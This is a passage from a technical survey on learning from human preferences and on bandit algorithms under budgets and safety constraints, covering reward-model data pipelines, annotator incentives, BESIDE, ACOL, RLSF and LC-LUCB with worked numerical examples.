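Searching for the best question is itself hard, because 20 products allow more than a million sets of two or more options. Fukuda and Inoue sort the sets by size, divide them into blocks and test one set from each block. They then draw most further candidates from the most promising block and a few from the others. They prove that this search is more efficient than drawing sets at random, and test the whole method in simulations.

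### A small human set and a large automatic one

Developers who want millions of labels usually have to get most of them from machines. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and trained reward models on 26 million of them. People took part only in the first stage, which covered about one million pairs and also used machine labels; the second stage was fully automatic. The reward models had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and the best one had a higher average score across seven benchmarks than any earlier open model they tested, including some with 70 billion.

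The first stage ran for eight rounds. People labelled a "gold" set under a strict protocol and a group of language models labelled a "silver" set. In each round, the pipeline trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. It then looked for unlabelled pairs similar to the gold pairs that the reward model had trouble with. For each gold pair, it retrieved up to

- 8 similar pairs, if the reward model preferred the wrong response
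- 8(1 − P_gold) similar pairs, rounded up, if it preferred the right one, where P_gold is the probability it gave to the response people preferred

The pipeline tested the reward model on pairs that people had labelled and used the model's errors to direct its search for new pairs. Language models then labelled the retrieved pairs after seeing similar human-labelled examples.

This rule doesn't distinguish between what the reward model has yet to learn and what no model could predict. In the small instance, a reward model with the correct weights would still disagree with 12 per cent of the individual accuracy labels and 38 per cent of the brevity labels, because people's answers are noisy. On average, the rule would retrieve 1.8 new pairs for each accuracy pair and 5.5 for each brevity pair, even though the expected information gain would be zero for both. The strict protocol reduces this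 problem by making the gold labels less noisy, but it can't remove real disagreement between people.

In the second stage, the pipeline kept a pair without relabelling it if the reward model's prediction was confident and matched the existing label. This avoids paying for labels that would probably change nothing, but it also keeps wrong labels when the reward model confidently makes the same mistake.

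The value of a machine label depends on the kind of error it contains. If a machine reverses a person's answer at random 20 per cent of the time, and the learner knows this rate, a machine label carries 35 per cent as much information as a human label on the brevity comparison and 19 per cent as much on the accuracy comparison. Because machine labels cost a hundredth as much, they provide about 35 and 19 times as much information, respectively, for the same money.

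More machine labels do not remove a systematic error. If a machine labeller gives brevity a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5, even unlimited labels from it leave an error of 0.3. An estimate from 47 human labels on the brevity comparison has a standard error of the same size. Beyond that point, human labels that reveal the machine's bias are more useful than additional machine labels. This is why PCAL always buys some correct answers, and it is also a reason for the Skywork pipeline to test its reward models on human labels.

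### Annotators who lean on AI

*Skywork-Reward-V2* let its annotators consult search engines and language models but did not allow them to rely fully on a language model for a label. Such a rule is hard to enforce because a label copied from a model looks the same as one the annotator thought through.

Copying can do more damage than random mistakes. Suppose an AI assistant always recommends the longer response in the brevity comparison, and annotators copy it half of the time. The shorter response then wins 31 per cent of the time instead of 62, and the estimated brevity weight approaches −0.79 instead of 0.5. If annotators copy more than about a fifth of their answers, the estimate has the wrong sign, and buying more labels reduces the uncertainty around it without correcting the sign.

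Paying for accuracy seems like an obvious remedy, but it works worse as the AI gets better. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, consider annotators who see an AI's answer and choose how carefully to check it. Suppose that an annotator who makes an effort e, between 0 and 1, catches a share e of the AI's errors, and that the effort is as unpleasant as losing e²/2 in pay. If each correct answer earns R, checking only pays off when the AI is wrong, so the annotator chooses

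e = R × AI error rate

To get an effort of 0.5, the developer has to pay 5 per correct answer if the AI errs 10 per cent of the time, 50 if it errs 1 per cent of the time, and 500 if it errs 0.1 per cent of the time. Ordinary test questions with known answers don't help, because the AI usually gets those right too.

Yin and colleagues prove that every payment scheme based only on accuracy has this problem, including schemes that give a bonus for a high overall score. But their general result is weaker than the one for a fixed reward per correct answer. It shows that when annotators value money in proportion to its amount, the payment must grow at least like the logarithm of one over the error rate. As the error rate falls from 10 to 0.1 per cent, this logarithm only triples, whereas the fixed reward per correct answer grows a hundredfold. The theorem does not establish whether any scheme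 comes close to the logarithmic lower bound.

Their solution is to plant errors. In a small, random share of the tasks, the developer deliberately shows a wrong AI answer and pays a bonus if the annotator corrects it. In the example, the effort becomes

e = share of planted errors × bonus

which doesn't depend on the AI's error rate. With errors planted in 5 per cent of the tasks and a bonus of 10, annotators again make an effort of 0.5. The bonuses come to only 0.25 per task on average, because annotators catch half of the planted errors. Yin and colleagues also choose the share of planted errors together with the tasks to be labelled, under a single budget. In their experiments, this gave smaller errors for the same money than ordinary active learning or planted errors alone.

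Paying annotators to catch planted errors in an AI's recommendations only works if they can't tell those errors from real ones. Developers can plant errors by altering the AI's answers, or reuse mistakes that people corrected earlier, which look more natural but may be in short supply. A planted error also needs a known right answer, which some preference comparisons lack. A developer can show a recommendation for a response with an invented citation and pay anyone who rejects it, but can't do the same for two responses of nearly equal quality. Annotators may therefore learn to look for obvious mistakes and still copy the AI on close calls, where their own opinion matters most.

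### Comparisons that use up a limited resource

So far, only labels have had prices, but the options being compared can have them too. For example, a large language model uses more computation to generate a response than a small one does. In *Cost-Aware Best Arm Identification via Dueling Feedback*, Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026) try to find the best of several models when the price of a comparison is the sum of the prices of the two models compared. They assume that one model beats each of the others more than half the time, and aim to identify it with an error probability of at most δ.

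To do this, the learner has to show that every other option loses to something. Each losing option can be ruled out by whichever opponent does it most cheaply, so the average spending must be at least

log(1/(4δ)) × Σ over losing options of the smallest (pᵢ + pⱼ)/Dᵢⱼ

where i is the losing option, j ranges over the opponents that beat it, pᵢ and pⱼ are the prices of the two options, and Dᵢⱼ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their win probability and a tie.

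The cheapest way to rule out a model may be to compare it with a model other than the winner. Suppose model A has a price of 10 and models B and C each have a price of 1. A beats B and B beats C 70 per cent of the time, and A beats C 84 per cent of the time. For δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 12 comparisons to rule out C against A, at a total cost of 135, or 39 against B, at a total cost of 78. Only A can rule out B, which costs about 430, so comparing C with B instead of A lowers the minimum total cost from 566 to 509.

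The algorithm estimates the win probabilities, works out the best way to divide comparisons among the pairs, and follows it without neglecting any pair. Its spending approaches the lower bound as δ goes to zero. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models, it spent less than a version that ignored prices. A variant with a different stopping rule spent even less, although the paper doesn't prove that its spending approaches the bound. These tests used an error probability of one in ten billion, which is far stricter than most developers need and favours methods designed for very small δ.

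In other settings, the learner also wants the options it shows to be good. A shop that tests products on real customers loses sales when it shows poor ones, and it may run out of stock. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) introduced a general model in which every choice earns a reward and uses up resources, and the process stops when any resource runs out. The best plan often mixes different choices. If one kind of question takes an hour of a doctor's time, another takes an hour of a lawyer's time, and there are 100 hours of each, alternating between the two gives twice as many answers as asking only one kind.

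The model also covers a developer who doesn't know what price annotators will accept. The developer offers each annotator a price for a task and sees whether the annotator takes it. A low offer saves money if it is accepted, but the developer gets no work from an annotator who refuses. Badanidiyuru and colleagues show that, with T annotators and a budget of B, the shortfall in completed tasks compared with the best plan is at most of order T/B^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors.

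*Think Before You Duel* (Deb, Saha and Banerjee, 2024) extends the model to pairwise comparisons and shows that a limited resource can put some information out of reach. In one of its examples, with illustrative numbers added, option A beats B 55 per cent of the time and C 60 per cent of the time, while B and C each beat the other half the time. An option's reward is its chance of beating A. Each showing of A uses one unit of the resource, and showing B or C uses none. Once the resource runs out, the learner should show B, which has a higher reward than C, but it can't discover this by comparing B with C. It needs roughly 400 comparisons with A to tell them apart. A learner with far fewer units has to guess, and if it guesses wrong, it loses reward in every remaining round.

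This problem can't occur under the Bradley–Terry model. If A beats C more often than it beats B, then B must beat C, in this case 55 per cent of the time, and the learner can work this out without using any of the resource. Deb and colleagues show more generally that assumptions of this kind remove the problem in the example. A shared reward therefore saves money as well as labels, because cheap comparisons can replace expensive ones. But these assumptions don't help if the budget is too small to try the options often enough.

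Their algorithm scores each option by its average chance of beating the others and adds

α × (budget per round − resource used by the option)

The learner uses the Lagrange multiplier α to penalise spending, raising it when it spends faster than the budget allows and lowering it when it spends more slowly. It then favours options with high total scores but keeps trying the others. It can't show the two options with the most optimistic scores, as standard methods for this kind of budget would, because it could be comparing an option with itself.

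The regret after T rounds is at most of order T^(2/3) when the number of options is fixed and the budget grows in proportion to T. In tests on artificial data and on people's preferences between cars, two methods that ignored resource use collected more reward at first, but they ran out of resources early and finished with less reward in total. When no option used any resource, one of these two methods, a form of Thompson sampling, did better than the new algorithm.

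Shared features make the problem easier. Liu (2025), in *On Preference-based Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks*, assumes a linear model and proves a regret of order √T, up to a logarithmic factor, when the budget grows in proportion to T. The guarantee also covers budgets as small as order √T, although the regret is then larger. Deb and colleagues' method needs a larger budget, of order T^(3/4), if it has to estimate the best achievable reward first. For 10,000 rounds, √T is 100 and T^(3/4) is 1,000.

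## Learning an unknown safety limit while searching for the best option

The labelling budget is known in advance, but which options are safe usually isn't. Even when the limit τ is known, the learner has to measure an option's harm score to determine whether it is within the limit, and the option that looks best may turn out to exceed it.

*Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2021) studies how to find the best option when every test has to be safe, as well as the final choice. This is stricter than testing in simulation, where a carmaker can try unsafe controllers as long as the one it finally installs is safe.

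### Two ways to rule out an option

To recommend an option, the learner has to show that it is feasible and that no other feasible option is better. An option's safety margin is s = τ − νᵀφ, which is negative if the option exceeds the limit. The number of noisy measurements needed to distinguish a quantity from zero is inversely proportional to its square, so safety margins and differences in value that are close to zero require the most measurements.

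Suppose there are three options:

| Option | Value | Safety margin | Effort to settle its safety | Effort to show that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | +0.5 | 4 | – |
| B | 0.95 | −0.5 | 4 | 400 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.05 | 400 | 1.6 |

The learner should rule out B on safety, because B is clearly unsafe but nearly as good as A. C is only just unsafe but much worse than A, so the learner should rule it out on value. Ruling out both and showing that A is safe takes 9.6 units in total, 4 of them for A. A learner that first determines whether each of the three options is safe needs 408 units.

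The difference is just as large in numbers of measurements. Suppose each measurement returns both the value and the harm score of one option, with noise of standard deviation 1, and the learner wants a margin of two standard errors. It then needs 16 measurements of A, 16 of B and 11 of C, or 43 in total. If it first determines whether each option is safe, it needs 1,632 measurements, and if it first ranks all three by value, it needs more than 6,400.

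The learner can rule out C for having a lower value than A only once it knows that A is safe. If A's margin were −0.5, no option would be safe, and the learner would need the full 400 units to show that C is unsafe. If A's margin were +0.05, the learner would need 400 units to show that A is safe. A fourth option with a value of 0.7 and a margin of +0.5 would then be useful, although it isn't the best. The learner could show that this option is safe with 4 units and use it to rule out C with another 4, while A's safety was still uncertain.

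### BESIDE

Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning with Safety Constraints*, turn this reasoning into an algorithm called BESIDE, short for Best Safe Arm Identification ("arm" is the usual word for an option in this literature). Each measurement returns a noisy reward and a noisy harm score, both linear in the option's features. The algorithm works in rounds, and its tolerance e halves in each round. A round has three phases:

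1. Choose a design that reduces the uncertainty about the harm scores, and take the measurements. An option gets few of them if the previous rounds suggest that it is far from the limit or much worse than a safe alternative.
2. Estimate the harm weights ν from these measurements, and work out which options are now certain to be safe.
3. Choose a second design and take more measurements, this time to estimate how much worse each option is than the best one that is certain to be safe.

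After the last round, BESIDE takes a final set of measurements and picks the best option that is safe to within the final tolerance ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the recommended option's reward is within ε of the best safe option's, and its harm score is at most τ + ε, so it can slightly exceed the limit τ. A developer who can't accept this could run the algorithm with a limit of τ − ε, but might then miss a good option whose harm score is between τ − ε and τ.

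The bound on the number of measurements has two main terms. Let A(λ) be the average of φφᵀ over the measured options, weighted by the design shares λ. For option i, let excessᵢ be the amount by which it exceeds the limit, or zero if it is feasible. Let shortfallᵢ be the amount by which its reward falls short of the best option with a margin of at least e, or zero if it doesn't. With φ* for the features of the best safe option, the terms are

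safety: minimum over λ of the largest φᵢᵀA(λ)⁻¹φᵢ / (|sᵢ| + excessᵢ + shortfallᵢ + e)²

optimality: minimum over λ of the largest (φᵢ − φ*)ᵀA(λ)⁻¹(φᵢ − φ*) / (excessᵢ + shortfallᵢ + e)²

Each term uses whichever tolerance e, from ε upwards, makes it largest. BESIDE needs at most a constant multiple of their sum in samples, apart from logarithmic factors and a smaller added term. The safety term measures how hard it is to find out which options are feasible, and the optimality term measures how hard it is to show that the other options are worse than the best one. A large excess or shortfall increases both denominators, so an option that is easy to rule out in one way adds little to either term. With ε = 0.05, the terms for the three options above are about 5 and 14, and neither includes the much larger 400.

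Camilleri and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the measurements needed by any algorithm that identifies the best safe option exactly. For the three options and δ = 0.05, it is about 22 measurements on average. BESIDE doesn't match this bound in general. The bound is based on a learner that already knows the answer and the easiest way to rule out each alternative, and only has to verify them. Camilleri and colleagues suspect that it is too low for a learner without that knowledge, which is plausible. But BESIDE's printed constants are also so cautious that, taken literally, they would require hundreds of thousands of measurements for the three options. For their experiments, Camilleri and colleagues used a simpler version that eliminates options as it goes.

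In the worst case, adding safety limits makes the search hardly any harder. With m limits and N options, BESIDE needs at most on the order of

d (log(mN) + log(1/δ)) / ε²

measurements if the learner can test exactly the options it can recommend. The number of limits matters so little because each measurement returns all m harm scores at once. A chemist, by contrast, may need a separate test for each property of a drug. *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility* (2025) covers this case with an algorithm that rules out each losing option by testing either its performance or just one of its limits. The number of tests therefore doesn't grow in proportion to the number of limits. The algorithm did better than its competitors on artificial data and on data from drug discovery.

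The best policy can mix options when the safety limit applies to its average harm score, as in *Learning to Explore with Lagrangians for Bandits under Unknown Linear Constraints* (2024). If B had a value of 1.5, a policy that chose A and B equally often would just meet the limit and have an average value of 1.25, more than A alone. The policy would still choose B, which is unsafe, half the time, and whether that is acceptable depends on the harm.

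### Why BESIDE needs two designs

Camilleri and colleagues give an example in which a design for comparing rewards is bad at checking safety. Suppose, for illustration, that two options have features (0.25, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.51). The reward is the first feature, the harm score is the second, and the limit on harm is 0.505. The second option has the higher reward but exceeds the limit by 0.005. The learner doesn't know the weights but can measure each feature's effect separately.

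The learner has to show that the second option is unsafe, and this depends on both estimated harm weights. The best design for this splits the measurements about 60/40 between the two features. The best design for comparing the two options instead spends 98 per cent of the measurements on the first feature, because the options hardly differ in the second. That design needs almost nine times as many measurements as the 60/40 split to show that the second option is unsafe.

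The disadvantage grows as the tolerance ε shrinks. In the paper's version of the example, any algorithm that uses only the reward design needs on the order of 1/ε³ measurements, while BESIDE needs on the order of 1/ε². In a second example, an algorithm that uses only the safety design needs on the order of 1/ε^1.5, while BESIDE needs on the order of 1/ε.

The experiments mainly compared BESIDE with a method that first measures every option's safety margin to the required tolerance and then looks for the best safe option. In one test, all the options were safe, but the best one was hard to certify and the second best was easy. BESIDE needed fewer measurements in this test and saved the most, about half, with 100 options. It also needed fewer on randomly generated linear problems.

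Camilleri and colleagues then applied the idea to real data, looking for the most accurate classifier whose false discovery rate (the share of its positive predictions that are wrong) stayed under a limit. There were far too many possible classifiers to run BESIDE directly, so they used a heuristic. It adds random noise to the labels collected so far, trains several classifiers on the noisy labels, and computes one design for checking their false discovery rates and another for comparing their accuracy. It then draws the next examples from an equal mixture of the two designs.

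The heuristic needed about half as many labels as random sampling to reach a given false discovery rate on a dataset of 48,842 people, where the task was to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The saving was similar on a smaller dataset of credit ratings. Random sampling was the only alternative tested, so these results don't show how much of the saving came from the safety design and how much from choosing labels actively at all.

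### When only the limit is unknown

Sometimes the reward is easy to calculate and only the safety of an option requires human judgement. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer who wants the cookie with the fewest calories that at least 95 per cent of customers like. The manufacturer can calculate the calories from the recipe, but has to bake the cookie and ask customers to find out whether they like it.

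Their algorithm, Adaptive Constraint Learning (ACOL), keeps a set of uncertain options. An option belongs to this set if

- the confidence interval for its harm score includes values on both sides of the limit, and
- its reward is higher than that of every option already certain to be feasible.

In each round, ACOL applies a G-optimal design to the uncertain set alone. It then updates the intervals and removes every option that is now certainly feasible, certainly infeasible or worse than a feasible one. When the set is empty, it stops and recommends the feasible option with the highest reward.

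With noise of standard deviation 1, the lower bound on the average number of measurements is

2 log(1/(2.4δ)) × minimum over λ of the largest φᵀA(λ)⁻¹φ / s²

where the maximum covers only options whose reward is at least as high as that of the best feasible option. The safety of an inferior option doesn't matter, however close it is to the limit. In the three-option instance, a learner that knows the rewards only has to show that A is feasible, because B and C are worse. For δ = 0.05, the bound is 17 measurements.

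ACOL doesn't know in advance that A is feasible, so it starts with all three options in the uncertain set. Its first round takes about 680 measurements. With high probability, these certify that A is feasible, so ACOL removes B and C and stops. In the worst case, ACOL needs on the order of d/s² measurements, up to logarithmic factors, where s is the smallest margin of any option. The lower bound has the same order for the hardest problems.

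In one artificial test, only two options were close to the limit, and the others varied in features that didn't affect the answer. Adding more such features increased the number of measurements needed by uniform sampling and by a G-optimal design over all options, but not by ACOL. ACOL came close to an ideal design that uses the true harm weights. In another test, a method that measured only options already known to be feasible was much slower than a greedy version of ACOL, which suggests that being allowed to test unsafe options can save many measurements.

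### Choosing a safe driving controller

Lindner and colleagues mainly apply their method to a simulated car that shares a three-lane road with another vehicle. The reward measures how closely the car keeps to a target speed. The harm score is a weighted sum of breaches of other rules. The largest weights are on driving too close to another car (0.8) and driving backwards (0.5), with smaller weights on leaving the road, speeding and straying from the lane. The learner chooses from a fixed set of controllers and must find the best one whose harm score is within the limit.

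Here the learner receives yes-or-no answers about whether a controller is feasible instead of numerical scores. Lindner and colleagues scale the harm scores to lie between −1 and 1, with the limit at zero. The probability of an "infeasible" answer is then (harm score + 1)/2. A controller exactly at the limit gets each answer half the time, and one with a margin of 0.05 still gets the wrong answer 47.5 per cent of the time. The theory for numerical scores applies because the score can be calculated from the average answer.

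ACOL found the right controller with fewer answers than the other methods that have guarantees, but it needed about 100,000. The greedy version needed only about 1,000 when it used narrower intervals chosen by trial and error. These intervals have no guarantee, but every run with them found the right controller once they were wider than a certain threshold. A simulation supplied all the answers. A real person would probably give the same answer when shown the same controller again, so their repeated answers would add less information than the theory assumes.

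### Constraints and penalties

A developer could instead subtract a penalty for harm from the reward and let the learner maximise

θᵀφ − α νᵀφ

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Lindner and colleagues compared this with a limit in three driving scenarios. In the first, the car had to keep to its target speed. In the second, it had to pull over to the right of the road, and in the third, three vehicles blocked the road ahead.

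The penalty needed a different strength in each scenario, while the limit needed no adjustment. When reused for the second task, the penalty was so strong that the car failed to pull over. On the blocked road, the car with the penalty tried to drive between the vehicles to keep up its speed, while the car with the limit stopped. In every scenario, the weakest penalty found to make the car safe gave it a lower reward than the limit did.

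The reason is that α is an exchange rate between reward and harm, and the right rate depends on which options are available. Suppose the harm limit is 1. In one task, a fast controller has a reward of 3 and a harm score of 1.5, and a careful one has a reward of 1 and a harm score of 0.5. Only the careful controller is within the limit, but it has the higher penalised reward only if α is greater than 2. In another task, both controllers are within the limit, with rewards of 2 and 1 and harm scores of 0.9 and 0.1. The first is better, but it has the higher penalised reward only if α is less than 1.25. Choosing the highest reward within the limit therefore gives the right controller in both tasks, while no single α does.

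Even within one task, there may be no penalty weight α that selects the best safe option. Suppose three options have rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and harm scores of 0, 0.9 and 1.5, and the limit rules out only the third. The second option is then the best safe one, but a penalty selects the third if α is below 2 and the first if α is above 2. This can explain why even a well-tuned penalty led to a lower reward in the driving scenarios.

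However, the driving comparison used the true harm weights, not ACOL's estimates, so it shows that a known limit transfers well but not that a learned one does. ACOL could be at a disadvantage when a limit is reused, because it stops measuring options that don't matter for the current reward. In the three-option instance, it never determines whether C is safe. If C has the highest reward in the next task, the learner has to start measuring again. A developer who plans to reuse a limit should therefore spread measurements across the options more evenly than a single task requires.

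### Learning from verdicts on whole movements

A harm score may not be linear in any features the developer can list. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) instead learns the score by training a neural network on an evaluator's verdicts. Its method, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), also assumes that the reward and the limit are known. RLSF repeatedly runs the current policy, collects verdicts on its movements, and updates both the learned harm score and the policy.

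The program divides a movement into segments, and the evaluator watches it and marks each segment as safe or unsafe. One unsafe moment makes the whole segment unsafe. In principle, the probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities for its moments, but this product becomes tiny in long segments. With 100 moments that are each 95 per cent likely to be safe, it is 0.6 per cent. Such small probabilities make training unstable, so RLSF gives every moment the label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier on these labels.

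With enough data, the classifier's estimate for a situation is the share of its appearances that were in safe segments. RLSF treats the situation as unsafe if this share is below one half. An unsafe situation never appears in a safe segment, so its share is zero. A harmless situation that often occurs shortly before a crash may also fall below one half. The only possible error is therefore to treat a harmless situation as unsafe, so a policy that meets the limit under the learned harm score also meets the true one. This guarantee requires error-free verdicts and feedback on every situation the policy encounters.

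To save the evaluator's time, RLSF queries them only about trajectories that contain enough new states, so the number of queries falls as the policy stops visiting unfamiliar states. In one comparison, this rule used about 1,950 queries on average and did better than random or uncertainty-based selection with 2,000. Unlike ACOL, RLSF doesn't choose queries based on whether the answer could change which policy is best.

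The table compares RLSF with a standard method that knows the true harm score. The first three tasks allow no violations, and their safety figure is the percentage of time steps with a violation. For the other tasks, the safety figure is the total harm score, with the limit in brackets.

| Task | Reward, harm known | Reward, RLSF | Safety, harm known | Safety, RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,947 | 2,783 | 0.16% | 0.05% |
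| Point Circle | 45.3 | 36.4 | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Car Circle | 14.3 | 9.4 | 0.84% | 0.54% |
| Point Goal (40) | 26.2 | 24.7 | 34.2 | 35.1 |
| Car Goal (40) | 27.4 | 24.3 | 41.7 | 41.3 |
| Point Push (35) | 6.0 | 2.7 | 26.1 | 30.5 |

Chirra and colleagues report that RLSF reached roughly 80 per cent or more of the standard method's reward in seven of eleven tasks. The comparison slightly disadvantages RLSF, because it uses RLSF's average results but the standard method's best run. In Car Circle, RLSF lost part of the reward because its classifier was too conservative. Loosening the limit raised the reward there, but loosening it too far removes the safety guarantee.

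Chirra and colleagues also tested whether a learned harm score transfers to a different robot, which the driving comparison did not. They learned the score with a simple simulated robot, then used it without further feedback to train a four-legged robot called Doggo on the same task. In the Circle task, Doggo's violation rate was 0.18 per cent, compared with 0.63 per cent when it trained with the true harm score, but its reward was 26 per cent lower. In the Goal task, its harm score was 37.3, within the limit of 40, and its reward was 17 per cent lower. These averages, from only three runs, are encouraging for reusing a learned limit, but the researchers did not compare it with a penalty or test it on a new task or with a new reward.

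A script supplied all the verdicts in these experiments. In the driving, Goal and Push tasks, it judged every moment separately, which would be very laborious for a person. An untrained driving policy was so dangerous that almost every longer segment would have been judged unsafe, and the verdicts would not have shown which moments were unsafe.

### From numerical scores to comparisons

BESIDE and ACOL both learn from noisy numerical scores of single options, not from comparisons. No published extension of either appears to learn both the reward and the harm score from comparisons. The closest work is perhaps *Constrained Preferential Bayesian Optimization and Its Application in Banner Ad Design* (2025), which learns how attractive a design is from comparisons but measures its harm score, or any other restricted quantity, directly and without noise. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) combines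 comparisons with a limit, but that limit applies to every round of data collection.

Comparisons alone can't locate a limit, so *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) learns a movement's harm score from both comparisons and labels marking the movement as safe or unsafe. Questions about harm also have to be separate from questions about quality. If people only say which option they prefer overall, we can learn only a combination like θ − αν from their answers, which is a reward with a penalty and not a limit. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) studies preferences that mix several unknown aims in this way.

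One could extend BESIDE by comparing each option with a reference whose harm score is exactly τ. If harm judgements follow the Bradley–Terry model, people call the option more harmful than the reference with probability σ(−s), which has the same form as a yes-or-no judgement of safety. In the three-option instance, it would take about 68 such comparisons to show that A is safe and another 68 to show that B isn't. Showing that A is better than C would take about 29 ordinary comparisons. Showing that A is better than B, or that C is unsafe, would take about 6,400.

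The learner would therefore still save most of its effort by ruling out each option in the easier way. But each label would now help with only one of the two questions, so the learner would have to choose which question to ask. It would also need a reference that people agree is exactly at the limit. If the reference's harm score were 0.1 too high, the learner would wrongly judge C safe, and more comparisons with that reference would never reveal the mistake.

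## Staying within safety limits during data collection

BESIDE and ACOL may measure any option, including unsafe ones, as long as the option they finally recommend is safe. A hospital that adjusts a drug dose on real patients can't do this, because each dose must be known to be safe before a patient receives it.

The learner needs trials to find out which options are safe, but those trials must also stay within the safety limits. The usual solution is to start from an option already known to be safe and move away from it in small steps.

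### Growing the safe set

Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, set out this construction in an algorithm called LC-LUCB. Each trial returns a noisy reward and a noisy harm score, both linear in the features of the option. The starting option has a known reward r₀ and a known harm score c₀ below the limit τ. In every round, the learner takes four steps:

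1. Estimate the reward weights θ and the harm weights ν from all the trials so far.
2. Calculate a pessimistic harm score for each option, which is roughly ν̂ᵀφ + w√(φᵀA⁻¹φ). Here A is the sum of φφᵀ over past trials plus a multiple of the identity matrix, and w sets the width of the interval.
3. Admit only the options whose pessimistic harm score is at most τ.
4. Try the admitted option with the highest optimistic reward.

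The starting option always passes the third step, so the learner always has something to try. As trials accumulate, the intervals shrink and more options pass. With high probability, no option the learner tries has an expected harm score above τ.

The method needs options between the starting option and the others, so Pacchiano and colleagues assume that every blend of an available option with the starting option is also available. This assumption is reasonable for doses, speeds and controller settings, but it fails for most texts because there is usually no response halfway between two others.

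Suppose a robot's current controller has a harm score of 0.2 and the limit is 0.5. A new controller has a true harm score of 0.45, but at first the learner can assume only that the score lies between 0 and 1. In the worst case the new controller scores 1, so a blend that gives it a share g has a harm score of 0.2 + 0.8g, and the learner can start with g = 0.375. If later trials show that the new controller's score is at most 0.6, the share can rise to 0.75. Once that upper bound falls to 0.5, the learner can use the new controller on its own.

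A trial in which the new controller has a small share provides little information about it, because its effect is small compared with the noise. The table shows how many trials the learner needs before it can admit the new controller on its own. It assumes noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, a margin of two standard errors, and estimates that stay close to the true values.

| Method of testing | Trials, starting harm score 0.2 | Trials, starting harm score 0.4 |
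|---|---|---|
| New controller alone (not allowed) | 400 | 400 |
| Blend fixed at the first safe share | 2,840 | 14,400 |
| Share raised after every trial | 550 | 1,060 |

Raising the share as the data arrive therefore removes most of the extra work. However, if the starting option's safety margin, τ − c₀, is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the first safe share is only 17 per cent and the learner needs almost twice as many trials.

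### How the starting option affects regret

The same margin appears in the guarantee for LC-LUCB. If rewards and harm scores lie between 0 and 1, its regret after T rounds, compared with always using the best feasible option, is at most of order

(1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)) d√T

up to logarithmic factors. Without a safety limit, the usual bound is d√T. For a starting reward of 0.5, the factor in front is 2.7 with a margin of 0.3 and 6 with a margin of 0.1. A starting option that is already nearly as good as possible keeps the factor close to 1 unless its margin is tiny. (One sentence in the paper claims that a smaller ratio makes learning harder, but the theorem shows the opposite.)

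The factor arises because the best option may not be in the admitted set yet. Ordinary optimism relies on the best option being available, so Pacchiano and colleagues widen the interval for the reward, but not the one for harm, by a factor of

1 + 2(1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)

This is 4.3 or 11 in the two cases above. The wider interval makes some admitted blend look at least as good as the best feasible option really is. It also steers the learner towards directions where it has little data, and new data there can enlarge the safe set.

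In simulations with ten features, LC-LUCB had less regret than an earlier method based on Thompson sampling at each of three safety limits. Both methods stayed within the limits, and learning was harder when the limit was tighter.

Some of the difficulty is unavoidable. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that, over a long enough run, every algorithm has a regret of at least

(1 − r₀)/(21(τ − c₀)²)

on some problem. For a starting reward of 0.5, this is only 2.4 with a margin of 0.1, but 238 with a margin of 0.01. It is unknown whether the square in this formula is the best possible. In practice, a developer who can choose between two safe starting options shouldn't automatically take the one with the higher reward, because a lower harm score may let the learner improve faster.

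The learner can also start without knowing r₀ and c₀, as long as it knows the starting option is safe. It then repeats that option until it has a reasonable estimate of the margin, which takes longer when the margin is smaller.

### Average harm

A weaker limit caps only the average harm score of the learner's policy in each round, so the policy may mix safe and unsafe options at random. This is still stricter than a limit on total harm over all rounds, which would let the learner offset a dangerous policy in one round with a cautious one in a later round.

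*Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) introduced OPLB, an algorithm for this limit. OPLB follows the steps above but applies them to policies instead of single options. Its original regret bound was of order d√T/(τ − c₀), and the 2024 paper improved this to the same bound as for LC-LUCB.

A learner that chooses between options at random does not need to blend them. In the robot example, it can run the new controller alone in 37.5 per cent of rounds and the old one in the rest, because the average harm score would be 0.5 even if the new controller scored 1. Randomising also works when trials of one option give no information about another. In that case, if the limit applied to every option tried rather than to the average, the learner could never leave its starting option.

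Each trial of the new controller now gives full information. By the same calculation as before, the learner needs about 460 rounds instead of 550, and it runs the new controller alone in 400 of them. But if the new controller's harm score were really 0.9, the learner would still run it in about three of the first eight rounds. The average limit would allow this, even though people near the robot could be harmed in those rounds.

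### Expected harm that the learner never observes

*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) also limits the expected harm of every option tried, but its learner receives only a noisy loss (the negative of a reward) and never a harm score. The harm score depends on the same unknown weights as the loss, through a known matrix B. For example, a power company might know how customers' demand loads its network but not how demand responds to prices.

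Safe-LUCB needs no trials to find its first safe options. It is given an upper limit S on the length of the weight vector, so any option with features φ for which |Bφ| is at most τ/S must be safe. It tries random options from this region for a fixed number of rounds and uses the results to build a larger safe set. It then chooses optimistically within that set, updating the set as it goes.

The regret bound depends on the safety margin of the best feasible option, which Amani and colleagues call the safety gap. Over T rounds, the bound grows like √T if this margin is positive and the learner knows it, and like T^(2/3) if the margin is zero or unknown. For a million rounds, the two bounds are 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants.

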